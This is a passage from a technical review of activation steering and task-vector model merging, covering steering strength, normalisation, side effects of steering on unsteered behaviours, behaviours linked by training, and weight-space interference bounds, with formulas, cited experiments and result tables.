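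*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the $r^2$ rule. It analyses a simplified language model in which every concept is a set of words, and proves that steering with a small strength $\alpha$ raises the model's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts text, in proportion to $\alpha^2$. Cross-entropy followed the same U-shaped curve around zero in the real models tested. If the damage depends only on the squared length of the push, $M$ orthogonal vectors of equal length do $M$ times the damage of one. A model that can withstand $r^2$ times the damage of one minimal push can then take $r^2$ vectors of that length. But the quadratic law holds only for small strengths.

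Length is also an imperfect measure of damage, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's predictions by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore matches vectors by how much they change next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. For small pushes, this replaces the squared length $v^\top v$ with $v^\top F v$, where $F$ is a sensitivity matrix like the $K$ of Mudarisov and colleagues. Vectors in insensitive directions would use less of the budget, though they might also have less effect on behaviour.

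### What normalisation does to a strong push

The rescaling that each layer applies to its input is usually RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its length and multiplies each entry by a learned factor $g$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{|h|}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions. *Angular Steering* (2025) concludes from this that the next layer depends on the direction of a steered activation and not on its length. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds that RMSNorm shrinks signal and interference by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

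But the information about the text shrinks as well. If the combined push is orthogonal to the activation and $\eta$ times as long, the original activation reaches the next layer at $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ of its usual size. This is 89% for a push half as long as the activation, 71% for one of equal length and 45% for one twice as long. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength grows without bound, the model's predictions stop depending on the prompt and depend only on the steering direction. With several vectors, that would be the direction of their weighted sum.

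Normalisation can also weaken a particular vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a 2025 study of trained steering vectors, a vector added at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well than vectors added at neighbouring layers. Adding it after the next layer's normalisation instead removed most of the difference.

The layers may also correct a disturbed activation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared activations from real text with synthetic ones that had similar statistics. The synthetic ones behaved differently at first, often shrinking where natural ones grew, but became more like natural ones in later layers. The paper describes the space of activations as a cluster of basins that attract nearby points, and steering as moving an activation from one basin to another. This could explain why a vector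 needs a minimum strength, since the layers would undo a push that leaves the activation in its original basin. Dividing a fixed total strength among many vectors might then leave each one too weak to have any effect.

### Three vectors at twelve layers

Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, examined what happens inside a model when several vectors break its output. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, and the vectors were for empathy, accountability and minimalism. Deng computed each one as the difference between the mean activation for a statement of that attitude and the mean activation for a neutral prompt, then scaled it to length one. The three vectors had pairwise overlaps of 0.74 to 0.87. Deng added them to the attention output at 12 consecutive layers, 9 to 20, and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text:

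| Strength | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 9,091 |
| 0.3 | 80,186 |
| 0.5 | 127,598 |

Deng then examined the model's activations and next-token probabilities at a strength of 0.5, using a memo in which a chief executive explains why a project is closing. The norm of the residual stream rose to 3.4 times its normal value at layers 18 to 20, and the probability of the most likely next token fell from 43% to 11%. The overlap between the final activation and each steering direction was 0.64 to 0.66 with only that vector added, and 0.38 to 0.43 with all three added.

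Deng attributes the collapse to two independent causes. The growing length pushes activations outside the range they had in training, and the overlapping vectors weaken one another.

The added vectors cannot account for all of the growth in length. Even if each one had a strength of 0.5 and they all pointed the same way, 12 layers would add at most $12 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 18$. The stream normally has a length of 20 at layer 20, so the total would be at most 38, but Deng measured 68. The rest must have come from the layers' own response to the disturbance. This fits the finding by Finlayson and colleagues that activations grow modestly when they are near those of natural text and much faster in the surrounding region.

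By the last layer, the stream was only 9% longer than normal, yet the top token had a probability of just 11%. By then, the change in the stream's direction must have done more to flatten the prediction than its extra length. Deng took these measurements at a strength of 0.5, when the model had already stopped working. Perplexity had risen nearly sevenfold at a strength of 0.1, and that first decline may have had different causes.

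### Does overlap explain the lost alignment?

Deng argues that when similar vectors are added, their shared component accumulates and suppresses what is unique to each, so the sum aligns less with all of them. The effect is real but far too small. For three equal vectors with pairwise overlaps of 0.8, the overlap between the sum and each vector is

$$\frac{1 + 2(0.8)}{\sqrt{3\,(1+2(0.8))}} = \frac{2.6}{2.79} \approx 0.93$$

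A vector has an overlap of 1 with itself, so adding the other two lowers this only to 0.93.

Taking the rest of the activation into account makes the discrepancy clearer. If the rest is orthogonal to the steering vectors and one vector alone gives an alignment of 0.65, simple addition predicts an alignment of 0.86 for three vectors at the same strength. Deng calls 0.5 the total strength, which could mean that each of the three vectors was applied at only a third of that strength. The prediction would then be 0.58, still well above the 0.38 to 0.43 that Deng measured.

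The later layers are the more likely cause. The combined steering vector at full strength is 2.8 times as long as a single one, so it may move the activation into a region where these layers produce large outputs in other directions, which would reduce the alignment with all three vectors. The 11 layers after the last addition may also move the activation back towards values typical of natural text. Normalisation alone would not produce the drop, because under very strong steering the activation points almost entirely along the sum, which has an overlap of 0.93 with each vector.

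A single vector at 2.8 times the strength would make a useful control. If its alignment also fell, total strength would be the cause, and the overlap would matter only because it makes the sum longer.

### Keeping the length fixed

Deng's remedy, also called GEMS, changes the attention output without changing its length. At each layer and for each new token, it removes from every steering vector the components that point along the attention output or along the vectors already processed. It rescales what remains to length one, which gives orthogonal vectors $e_1, e_2, e_3$. If the attention output has length $n$ and direction $u$, its replacement is

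$$n\,(w_0 u + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + w_3 e_3), \qquad w_0^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2 = 1$$

The steering is strongest at layer 14 and tapers off towards both ends of the 12-layer window. Deng tested the method on the first 50 problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using the three vectors from the diagnosis:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 (92%) |
| GEMS | 49 (98%) |
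| GEMS without orthogonalising | 46 (92%) |
| GEMS without tapering | 48 (96%) |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer output | 2 (4%) |
| Plain addition | 2 (4%) |

The gap between GEMS and plain addition is far too large to be due to chance. GEMS solved only three more problems than the unsteered model, which had failed all three because it reached its 8,000-token limit before finishing. This is weak evidence that steering improved the model's mathematics.

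Accuracy stayed at 92% without orthogonalising, so overlap did not break the model. Holding the length fixed was not enough to prevent a breakdown, because accuracy collapsed when Deng applied the same method to the whole layer output. Deng attributes this collapse to the method corrupting factual knowledge in the feedforward layers.

Another possible explanation is the size of the change. The GEMS weights were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, which makes $w_0$ about 0.99 and rotates the attention output by less than 9 degrees. The attention output is only one contribution to the residual stream, so the stream probably changes much less. The same weights applied to the whole layer output rotate the entire stream at every layer, and these rotations could add up to almost 60 degrees over the tapered window.

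Steering strength also complicates the comparison between GEMS and plain addition. GEMS sets the strength as a fraction of the attention output's norm, while plain addition uses vectors of fixed norm, so the same weights can produce different strengths. On Wikipedia text, GEMS raised perplexity by 2.2%, while plain addition raised it about 1,700-fold. Comparing the two at equal perplexity would show whether GEMS steers better or just applies weaker steering.

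Other experiments suggest that steering should not always keep the activation at its original length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, steered seven models with single vectors and varied the direction and length of the activation separately. Classifiers could recognise concepts from the direction alone almost as well as from the full activation, but hardly at all from the length. Restoring the original length after simply adding the vector made little difference. But when they steered strongly towards a concept, making the activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. They suggest that strong steering at fixed length leaves too little room for the other information in the activation.

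The evidence that GEMS still steers is mostly qualitative. Deng shows excerpts in which the memo takes on more self-blame and plainer language as vectors are added, and reports similar shifts in three other models with 3 to 31 billion weights. Deng also took the 50 tokens that each vector favoured most when used alone and checked whether their probability still rose when three vectors acted together. It rose in 58% to 88% of 50 prompts, depending on the vector, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors. The changes were small, and for two of the six vectors the average probability fell slightly.

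Neither this test nor GSM8K accuracy measures how strongly a reader would notice all three attitudes in one reply. Benchmarks may also miss a loss of coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict when steered text would become incoherent. Deng tested no more than three vectors at once, so the experiments do not show how quickly the budget runs out as more vectors are added.

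## Side effects on behaviours that were not steered

Steering vectors often change behaviours that the operator did not mean to change. This can happen in three ways. First, the steering vector may overlap with another behaviour's vector at the layer where the operator adds it, which is the crosstalk in the earlier formulas. Second, the two vectors may be orthogonal at that layer, but later layers may turn the added vector into something that also produces the other behaviour. Third, the model may have learned during training to associate the two behaviours, for example because one kind of character shows both, so eliciting one brings out the other.

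### How common side effects are

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering affects 67 behaviours, such as giving examples or admitting uncertainty, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. For each model, they had about 50 vectors that each reliably changed its target behaviour. They added each of these vectors alone, at five strengths that left the text fluent. A separate language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

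On average, each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median change over the full range of strengths was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few changes exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Ong and colleagues tested random vectors in only six cases, but the result agrees with crosstalk theory, which predicts that a random vector barely affects any particular behaviour.

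A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Vectors that made replies more elaborate also increased initiative, explanation and the use of examples, while vectors that made replies terser reduced them. If several vectors share a side effect, it should accumulate like the push $M\rho$ from vectors with positive overlaps. This is untested because the experiment never combined vectors.

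*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects on established safety tests. The researchers steered three models with 2 to 8 billion weights for aims such as reducing hallucination or social bias. They used five methods, two of which remove a direction from the activations instead of adding a vector. Reasoning scores changed by less than two percentage points on average, probably in part because the researchers had discarded settings that strongly altered the model's predictions on ordinary prompts.

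Scores for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement changed more, by over 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5 points in the other models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Siu and colleagues also found that steering for another purpose can weaken a model's refusals.

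Two vectors with the same purpose can have different side effects. In Llama, two methods reduced false claims about facts outside the prompt. One also reduced errors about the text in the prompt, while the other increased them.

Steering one behaviour doesn't always affect others, even closely related ones. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and flattery each changed the targeted behaviour in three models, with little effect on the other two behaviours.

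### What overlap predicts

According to the readout formula, a vector's side effect on another behaviour should be proportional to its overlap with that behaviour's vector. Ong and colleagues found that overlap explained 6% of the variation in side effects in the smaller Gemma model, 1% in the larger one and 19% in Qwen. Correcting for the directions in which activations vary most raised the Gemma figures to 21% and 23% but did not help in Qwen.

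Overlap was better at predicting the direction of large side effects. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 66% to 75% of cases, and in 89% to 95% of those that really were large. A large overlap is therefore a useful warning, but a small overlap is not evidence that a side effect will be small.

Steering towards one behaviour can increase a second, while steering towards the second reduces the first. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26%. Overlap between the two vectors cannot explain this, because it is the same in either order and so always predicts the same sign for both effects.

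Such cases are possible if later layers read a behaviour along a different direction from its steering vector, as with the probes of Garg and colleagues. Here is an invented example in two dimensions:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

The thoroughness vector raises the readout for disclosure by 0.5, while the disclosure vector lowers the readout for thoroughness by 0.5. The two steering vectors are geometrically independent, with zero overlap, but each still changes the behaviour that the other is meant to control.

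The forecasting method of Ong and colleagues also separates steering vectors from readout directions. From ordinary text, they fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the activation four or five layers after the steering layer, and a probe $r_j$ that recognises behaviour $j$ there. The predicted side effect of vector $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain overlap. Measurement noise limited the achievable correlation to about 0.8 to 0.9. Using the real change in activations instead of the map's prediction made little difference in most tests. But when the researchers also refitted the probes to the measured effects of other steering vectors, the correlation rose to 0.65 to 0.70. A dot product can therefore predict much of the pattern of side effects, but only with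 the right readout directions, which probes trained on ordinary text find only roughly.

The readout formula also has no term for how easily a behaviour changes. The choice of measured behaviour explained 34% to 49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the choice of steering vector explained only 5% to 15%.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap between steering vectors were the main cause of side effects, making the vectors orthogonal should remove most of them. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with vectors for the five main personality traits in psychology, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They steered a Llama and a Mistral model with one vector at a time and used another language model to rate the replies for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average differences between positive and negative steering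 across the five vectors:

| Model | Vectors | Change in the intended trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama | orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral | original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral | orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The method makes the new vectors orthogonal to one another, but not to the other traits' original vectors. If two original vectors overlap by 0.3, each new vector still overlaps the other trait's original vector by 0.15. Crosstalk along the original directions should therefore have roughly halved, but the largest side effects fell by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral. Many changes were close to the four-point maximum, which may have hidden part of the reduction.

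Bhandari and colleagues report less fluent replies after making the vectors orthogonal, and suggest that the procedure removes shared components that the model needs for fluent text. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, strict orthogonality substantially weakened the steering itself.

### Orthogonal vectors with the same effect

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) shows that steering vectors can be orthogonal and still have much the same effect. Jacob G-W started with a vector of length 7 that made a small Qwen model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. He then trained a new vector to produce the same average activations at layer 16, removing any component along the earlier vectors after each training step. Repeating this in the model's 2,048 dimensions gave 1,558 mutually orthogonal vectors before new ones shrank towards zero. Most of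 the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python but sometimes in other languages.

Jacob G-W offered two explanations but was not convinced that either was fully correct. One is that a model stores common features, such as code, in several directions so that it can use the one that interferes least with whatever else it is representing. If so, common features should have more vectors than rare ones. An early comparison seemed to support this, but Jacob G-W later found the measure misleading, and two less common behaviours also seemed to have about 800 vectors each.

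The other explanation is that the vectors are unnatural inputs that happen to trigger code. Their length was about 20, and those that Jacob G-W shortened to 7, the length of the original vector, no longer produced code. However, at their full length the vectors worked across different prompts, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The vectors might also all share a small component along a single direction for code, but this is probably not the whole explanation. Orthogonal vectors can share a component, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do along (1, 0). But the squares of their overlaps with any one direction can't add up to more than 1, so 800 vectors with equal overlaps can each have an overlap of at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.035. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.022. If an overlap of 0.035 were enough to make the model write code, at least one in twenty random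 vectors of the same length should do so too, which seems unlikely.

The average of the first 20 vectors did not produce code, but averages of $n$ vectors did when multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, which restores the length lost in averaging. The unscaled average therefore failed because it was too short, not because the vectors' effects cancelled.

Jacob G-W trained all the vectors to produce the same activations at layer 16, so the layers in between must turn orthogonal inputs into similar changes. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that vectors added at different layers of a Qwen model changed the final layer in similar directions, although they weren't directly trained to do so. The overlaps were at least 0.75 for all but the last steering layer. Some similarity is unsurprising, because these vectors were all trained to improve reasoning.

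Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why different vectors can have the same effect. A small push $\alpha v$ changes the model's next-token scores by approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

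and adding $v_0$ to the steering vector makes no difference. This covers only the immediate scores, and Guda found that some directions affect the text only several tokens later.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support their claim less strongly than their argument does. In Llama, two sentiment vectors with an overlap of −0.54 led to similar sentiment scores, which they interpret as equivalent effects. But the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much.

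Zero overlap at the steering layer therefore doesn't show that two vectors have independent effects. The number of orthogonal vectors that fit into the residual stream is also a poor guide to how many behaviours an operator can control separately, because about 800 orthogonal vectors can control the same behaviour. A better test would compare the vectors' effects after later layers have processed them, for example with the sensitivity-weighted overlap $v_i^\top K v_j$. A similar functional measure exists for merged weights.

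### Behaviours that training has tied together

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately linked unrelated behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B. For each of three fictitious characters, they generated 1,000 documents describing the character's two behaviours, mixed them with ordinary web text, and trained a copy of the model to predict the text. For example, one character explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone produced little or no change in either behaviour. But when the researchers then trained the model on one behaviour, the other appeared in 49% to 93% of replies.

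They next tested whether steering could also bring out the second behaviour. To compute a vector, they asked the model 20 questions under five system prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for a contrasting behaviour or a refusal. They sampled five replies for each pairing of question and prompt, which gave 500 replies of each kind. They discarded replies that had not followed their prompt, averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, and took the usual difference of means between the two kinds.

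Hahm and colleagues added the vector for one behaviour after a single layer, trying all 32 layers and a range of strengths with ten test questions per setting. At the best settings, every vector produced its own behaviour in all ten replies. It also produced the linked behaviour, although nobody had steered towards it:

| Steered behaviour | Linked behaviour | Highest rate of linked behaviour | After removing overlap |
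|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum research | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 70% | 60% |

In a model not trained on the documents, steering did not produce the linked behaviour at any layer or strength tested. The link therefore came from the documents, not from a general similarity between the behaviours.

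To test whether overlap explained the effect, Hahm and colleagues computed a vector $u$ for the linked behaviour and removed the steering vector's projection onto it:

$$\tilde{v} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{|u|^2}\,u$$

This makes the steering vector exactly orthogonal to $u$, so the test is stricter than the one with personality traits. The linked behaviour appeared about as often as before (last column), though at different layers and strengths. Each figure is the highest rate from many settings with ten replies each, so a 10-point difference is a single reply and means little.

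The test shows that the linked behaviour can appear without any overlap between the two computed vectors at the steering layer, but it doesn't rule out every kind of overlap. The vector $u$ is only an estimate of the direction that later layers respond to, so $\tilde{v}$ may still contain part of that direction. Later layers may also reintroduce the removed component. Removing $u$ from the activations at every later layer too would help to test this. The result would also mean little if the original overlap was close to zero, because the removal would have barely changed the vector.

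The link also appears without steering. System prompts that asked for only one behaviour brought out the other in 45% to 56% of replies on average. Links can also form chains. When one set of documents connected behaviours A and B and another connected B and C, training the model on A produced C in 64% to 100% of replies, although no document described A and C together. The link worked in both directions for two of the three characters, but training the model to discourage friendships did not make it talk like a rubber duck.

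Crosstalk theory treats behaviours as separate symbols that interfere only because their vectors overlap. It doesn't account for a model having learned to produce two behaviours together, so a wider residual stream or more nearly orthogonal vectors would not necessarily prevent this kind of side effect. These documents explicitly described the two behaviours as belonging together, so ordinary training data may create weaker links. Hahm and colleagues could stop the second behaviour from emerging by making the model unlearn it before further training, but only because they already knew which behaviour to remove.

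## Adding task vectors in weight space

A task vector changes a model's weights, so unlike a steering vector, it doesn't push every activation in the same direction. Each altered layer multiplies its new weights by its input activation, so the effect depends on the text. Even so, *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) argues that adding two task vectors to a model approximately adds, at each layer, the features of two models that have one vector each. Crosstalk on a given task's text then depends on how much the vectors for other tasks contribute to those features.

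### What one task gets from the sum

Task arithmetic adds the sum of $M$ task vectors, scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$, to the pre-trained weights. For any one task $i$, the merged model has three parts:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\tau_i + \lambda u_i, \qquad u_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\tau_j$$

Here $\lambda\tau_i$ is a share of the change that task $i$ needs, and $\lambda u_i$ contains the changes for all the other tasks. A larger $\lambda$ brings the change for task $i$ closer to full strength but enlarges the other changes by the same factor.

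Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, calculates what this costs. Close to the weights of the model fine-tuned on task $i$, the loss rises approximately with the square of the distance, and a matrix $H_i$ records how steeply it rises in each direction. The merged model's extra loss on task $i$, compared with the fine-tuned model, is then

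$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2\,\tau_i^\top H_i\tau_i \;-\; 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\tau_i^\top H_i u_i \;+\; \lambda^2\,u_i^\top H_i u_i\right]$$

The $(1-\lambda)^2$ term is the loss added by scaling down task $i$'s own vector, and the $\lambda^2$ term is the loss added by the other tasks' changes. The middle term lowers the loss if those changes point in the same direction as $\tau_i$ and raises it if they point in the opposite direction.

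Suppose this middle term is zero, and let $q = u_i^\top H_i u_i / \tau_i^\top H_i\tau_i$ be the ratio of the unwanted effect to the wanted one. The merged model then loses a share $(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 q$ of the improvement from fine-tuning. With $q = 0.5$, it loses 54% at $\lambda = 0.3$, 33% at $\lambda = 0.67$ and 50% at $\lambda = 1$. The best coefficient is $1/(1+q)$, which is also the share of the improvement that survives at that coefficient. Because $q$ varies between tasks, using a single $\lambda$ for all of them, as in *Dual-Tuned Experts* (2026), is a compromise. The quadratic formula also becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

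### Orthogonal weights and shared inputs

With two tasks and $\lambda = 1$, the extra loss on task $i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tau_j^\top H_i\tau_j$, as Moayedikia points out. This expression doesn't include the overlap between $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, so overlap in weight space is the wrong measure of interference. Task vectors can interfere even if their overlap is only about 0.00001, which is typical of two random vectors with seven billion entries.

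A single layer shows why orthogonal changes can interfere. When a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, a training step changes that matrix by approximately $y x^\top$, where $y$ is the direction in which training shifts the output. The changes for tasks A and B have the dot product

$$(y_A \cdot y_B)(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

This product is zero if either the inputs or the output directions are orthogonal. If the inputs are orthogonal, B's change has no effect on A's input. If only the output directions are orthogonal, B's change can still act at full strength on A's input and shift the output in a direction that A's training never involved, and later layers may well respond to that shift.

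*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025) also attributes conflicts to other tasks' weight changes acting on a task's inputs. Merged vision models recover most of their original performance, while merged language models lag behind, and the paper suggests this is because language tasks have more similar inputs. Interference also depends on the prompt. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), the code and safety vectors interfered more than the code and mathematics vectors did on code prompts, but not on mathematics prompts.

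Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives an exact condition for a simple case, in which the model's features stay fixed and training adjusts only a final linear layer to minimise squared error. Let $\Sigma_A$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over task A's inputs, which records how strongly they activate each feature. Adding $\tau_B$ to a model that solves task A perfectly raises the loss on A by

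$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\tau_B^\top \Sigma_A\,\tau_B$$

This is zero only if $\tau_B$ leaves the output unchanged on all of A's inputs. If every task vector has this property for every other task, the sum solves all the tasks perfectly.

Consider a model with two uncorrelated features whose output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Fine-tuning on task A changed only the first weight, so $\tau_A = (1, 0)$. The effect of adding task B's vector at full strength depends on how active the features are in A's texts:

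| Task B's vector | Overlap with A's vector | Mean square of each feature in A's texts | Extra loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 9 | 4.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 and 9 | 0.5 |

The orthogonal vector does nine times as much damage as the identical one when A's texts strongly activate the second feature. Task A depends on the second weight, but the pre-trained value was already correct, so $\tau_A$ has a zero there. *PACT* (2026) calls such directions load-bearing walls, and notes that merging methods that use only task vectors can't protect them.

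Task B's vector has to have no effect on A's inputs, which is stricter than being orthogonal to A's vector in any metric. Störk understates this condition by describing it as orthogonality in a metric set by each task's inputs. That orthogonality also holds in the row with a loss of 4.5, where $\tau_A^\top\Sigma_A\tau_B$ is zero.

Some losses are unavoidable. Suppose that both tasks use only the first feature, with a mean square of 1, and that A needs a weight of 1 while B needs −1. Any weight $w$ has a total loss of

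$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2 = w^2 + 1$$

which is never below 1. If both tasks needed a weight of 1, plain addition would overshoot to 2, but averaging the two vectors would solve both tasks perfectly. Rescaling can therefore repair the interference between tasks that agree on a shared direction, but not between tasks that disagree. Störk proves a general lower bound of $\tfrac{1}{4}\sigma_u\delta^2$ on the total loss, where $\delta$ is the disagreement along a shared direction and $\sigma_u$ measures how strongly both tasks use it.

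Protecting one task only moves this loss to another. In a simulation with two conflicting tasks, A and B, training on B raised the loss on A by 13.94. When Störk blocked all changes that affected A, the loss on A stayed at zero, but B was left with a loss of 13.94. Störk also merged models for recognising handwritten digits at five rotations. A merge that took each task's inputs into account reached 88.5% accuracy, close to the 90.3% of separate models. Its residual loss was 0.03, compared with 0.38 for a merge based on ordinary distances in weight space.

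These tests were small and used fixed features. In deep networks, where features change during training, the correlation between predicted and measured loss fell to about 0.4. Störk obtains an exact formula for deep networks by averaging the curvature along the path between the two sets of weights, or by comparing the networks' outputs directly. For squared error, learning B leaves a perfectly learned task A intact only if the network's outputs on A's inputs don't change.

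### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had earlier stated this requirement for task vectors under the name weight disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives the definition as follows, where $f(x;\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, $D_i$ is the set of inputs for task $i$, and each vector has its own coefficient $\alpha_j$:

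$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j \alpha_j\tau_j\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_i\tau_i) & \text{if } x \in D_i \\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

The merged model must behave on each task's inputs as if it contained only that task's vector, and like the original model on all other inputs.

This is stricter than keeping the loss low, because a merged model can produce different outputs that are just as good. It also assumes that the input identifies the task. If the same text could be a request for a translation or a summary, the definition requires two different outputs for one input. Störk finds the same limit, since the unavoidable loss disappears when the input fully reveals the task. Stating the task in the prompt might therefore reduce interference, if the layers containing the task vectors can distinguish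 the prompts.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) argues that disentanglement is the only necessary condition for task arithmetic, but that a disentangled model can still perform badly if an individual task vector works poorly at the chosen strength. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the disentanglement error was small only near the pre-trained weights. This is a reason to keep the sum of task vectors short, much as steering has to keep activations within a usable range.

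Linearised models, in which the output depends linearly on the weight changes, were more disentangled than ordinary models. Merging reduced their performance less, but their single-task accuracy was lower to begin with, and after merging they were still less accurate than ordinary models.

### Merges that reduce conflicts

Many merging methods modify the task vectors before adding them. TIES removes the smallest changes, chooses the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE randomly sets a fraction $p$ of each vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by $1-p$. For each weight, Fisher merging gives more influence to the models whose performance depends most on that weight.

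DARE drops entries and rescales the rest, which keeps the mean of every entry the same but adds random variation. For a quadratic loss, this variation can only increase the expected value of $u_i^\top H_i u_i$ or leave it unchanged. So, contrary to Moayedikia's suggestion, DARE can't shrink the effect of the other tasks' vectors on average in this case, and if it helps, it must be for another reason.

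Other methods work with whole directions instead of single weights. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TSV makes the main directions of different tasks' weight changes orthogonal, and AWD subtracts a component that the task vectors share. The AWD paper, *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024), reports that merged models improved as the overlap between the task vectors fell. This is consistent with the two-dimensional example. Orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee less interference, but removing a shared component can reduce it because similar tasks may share both inputs and weight changes.

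In *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) take the approach closest to a VSA. They assume that each task vector is a sum of many overlapping features, and they separate these features before merging the vectors. To do this, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a vector into a few active features out of a large set. In a test with four conflicting tasks, their method improved on the best competing method by 2.78%.

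### Eight tasks at once

When merging eight tasks, the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the choice of method. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, used five methods to merge eight fine-tuned models in several model families. Differences between tasks were highly significant, while those between methods were not. When they averaged eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging sentiment fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on WNLI, a two-choice test of pronoun understanding, fell from 78.9% to 19.7%.

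Guessing would score about 50% on WNLI, so crosstalk that only made the merged model's answers random can't explain this result. The model must have been systematically wrong, or have answered in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

Cao, Ran and colleagues also derive a limit from hidden states. If the hidden states of two fine-tuned models are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the squared distance from any merged model's hidden state to at least one of them is at least $\Delta^2/4$. This limit depends on the two models that differ most, not on how many models are merged. A wider hidden layer doesn't lower it, whereas in crosstalk theory more dimensions always help. However, distance between hidden states doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, since some differences have no effect on the answer.

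### The Gaussian-width argument

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that a limited parameter space restricts how many models can be merged usefully. They call the fine-tuned models experts and combine them with weights that add up to 1. Their explicit bound comes from a calculation about variance. They assume that the entries of every expert follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of experts has the same correlation $\rho$. The entries of an equal average of $M$ experts then have variance

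$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Adding the $M$-th expert lowers this variance by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/(M(M-1))$. If every new expert must lower it by at least $\Delta$, which here is a chosen threshold and not a distance, the number of experts has to satisfy

$$M(M-1) \le \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta}$$

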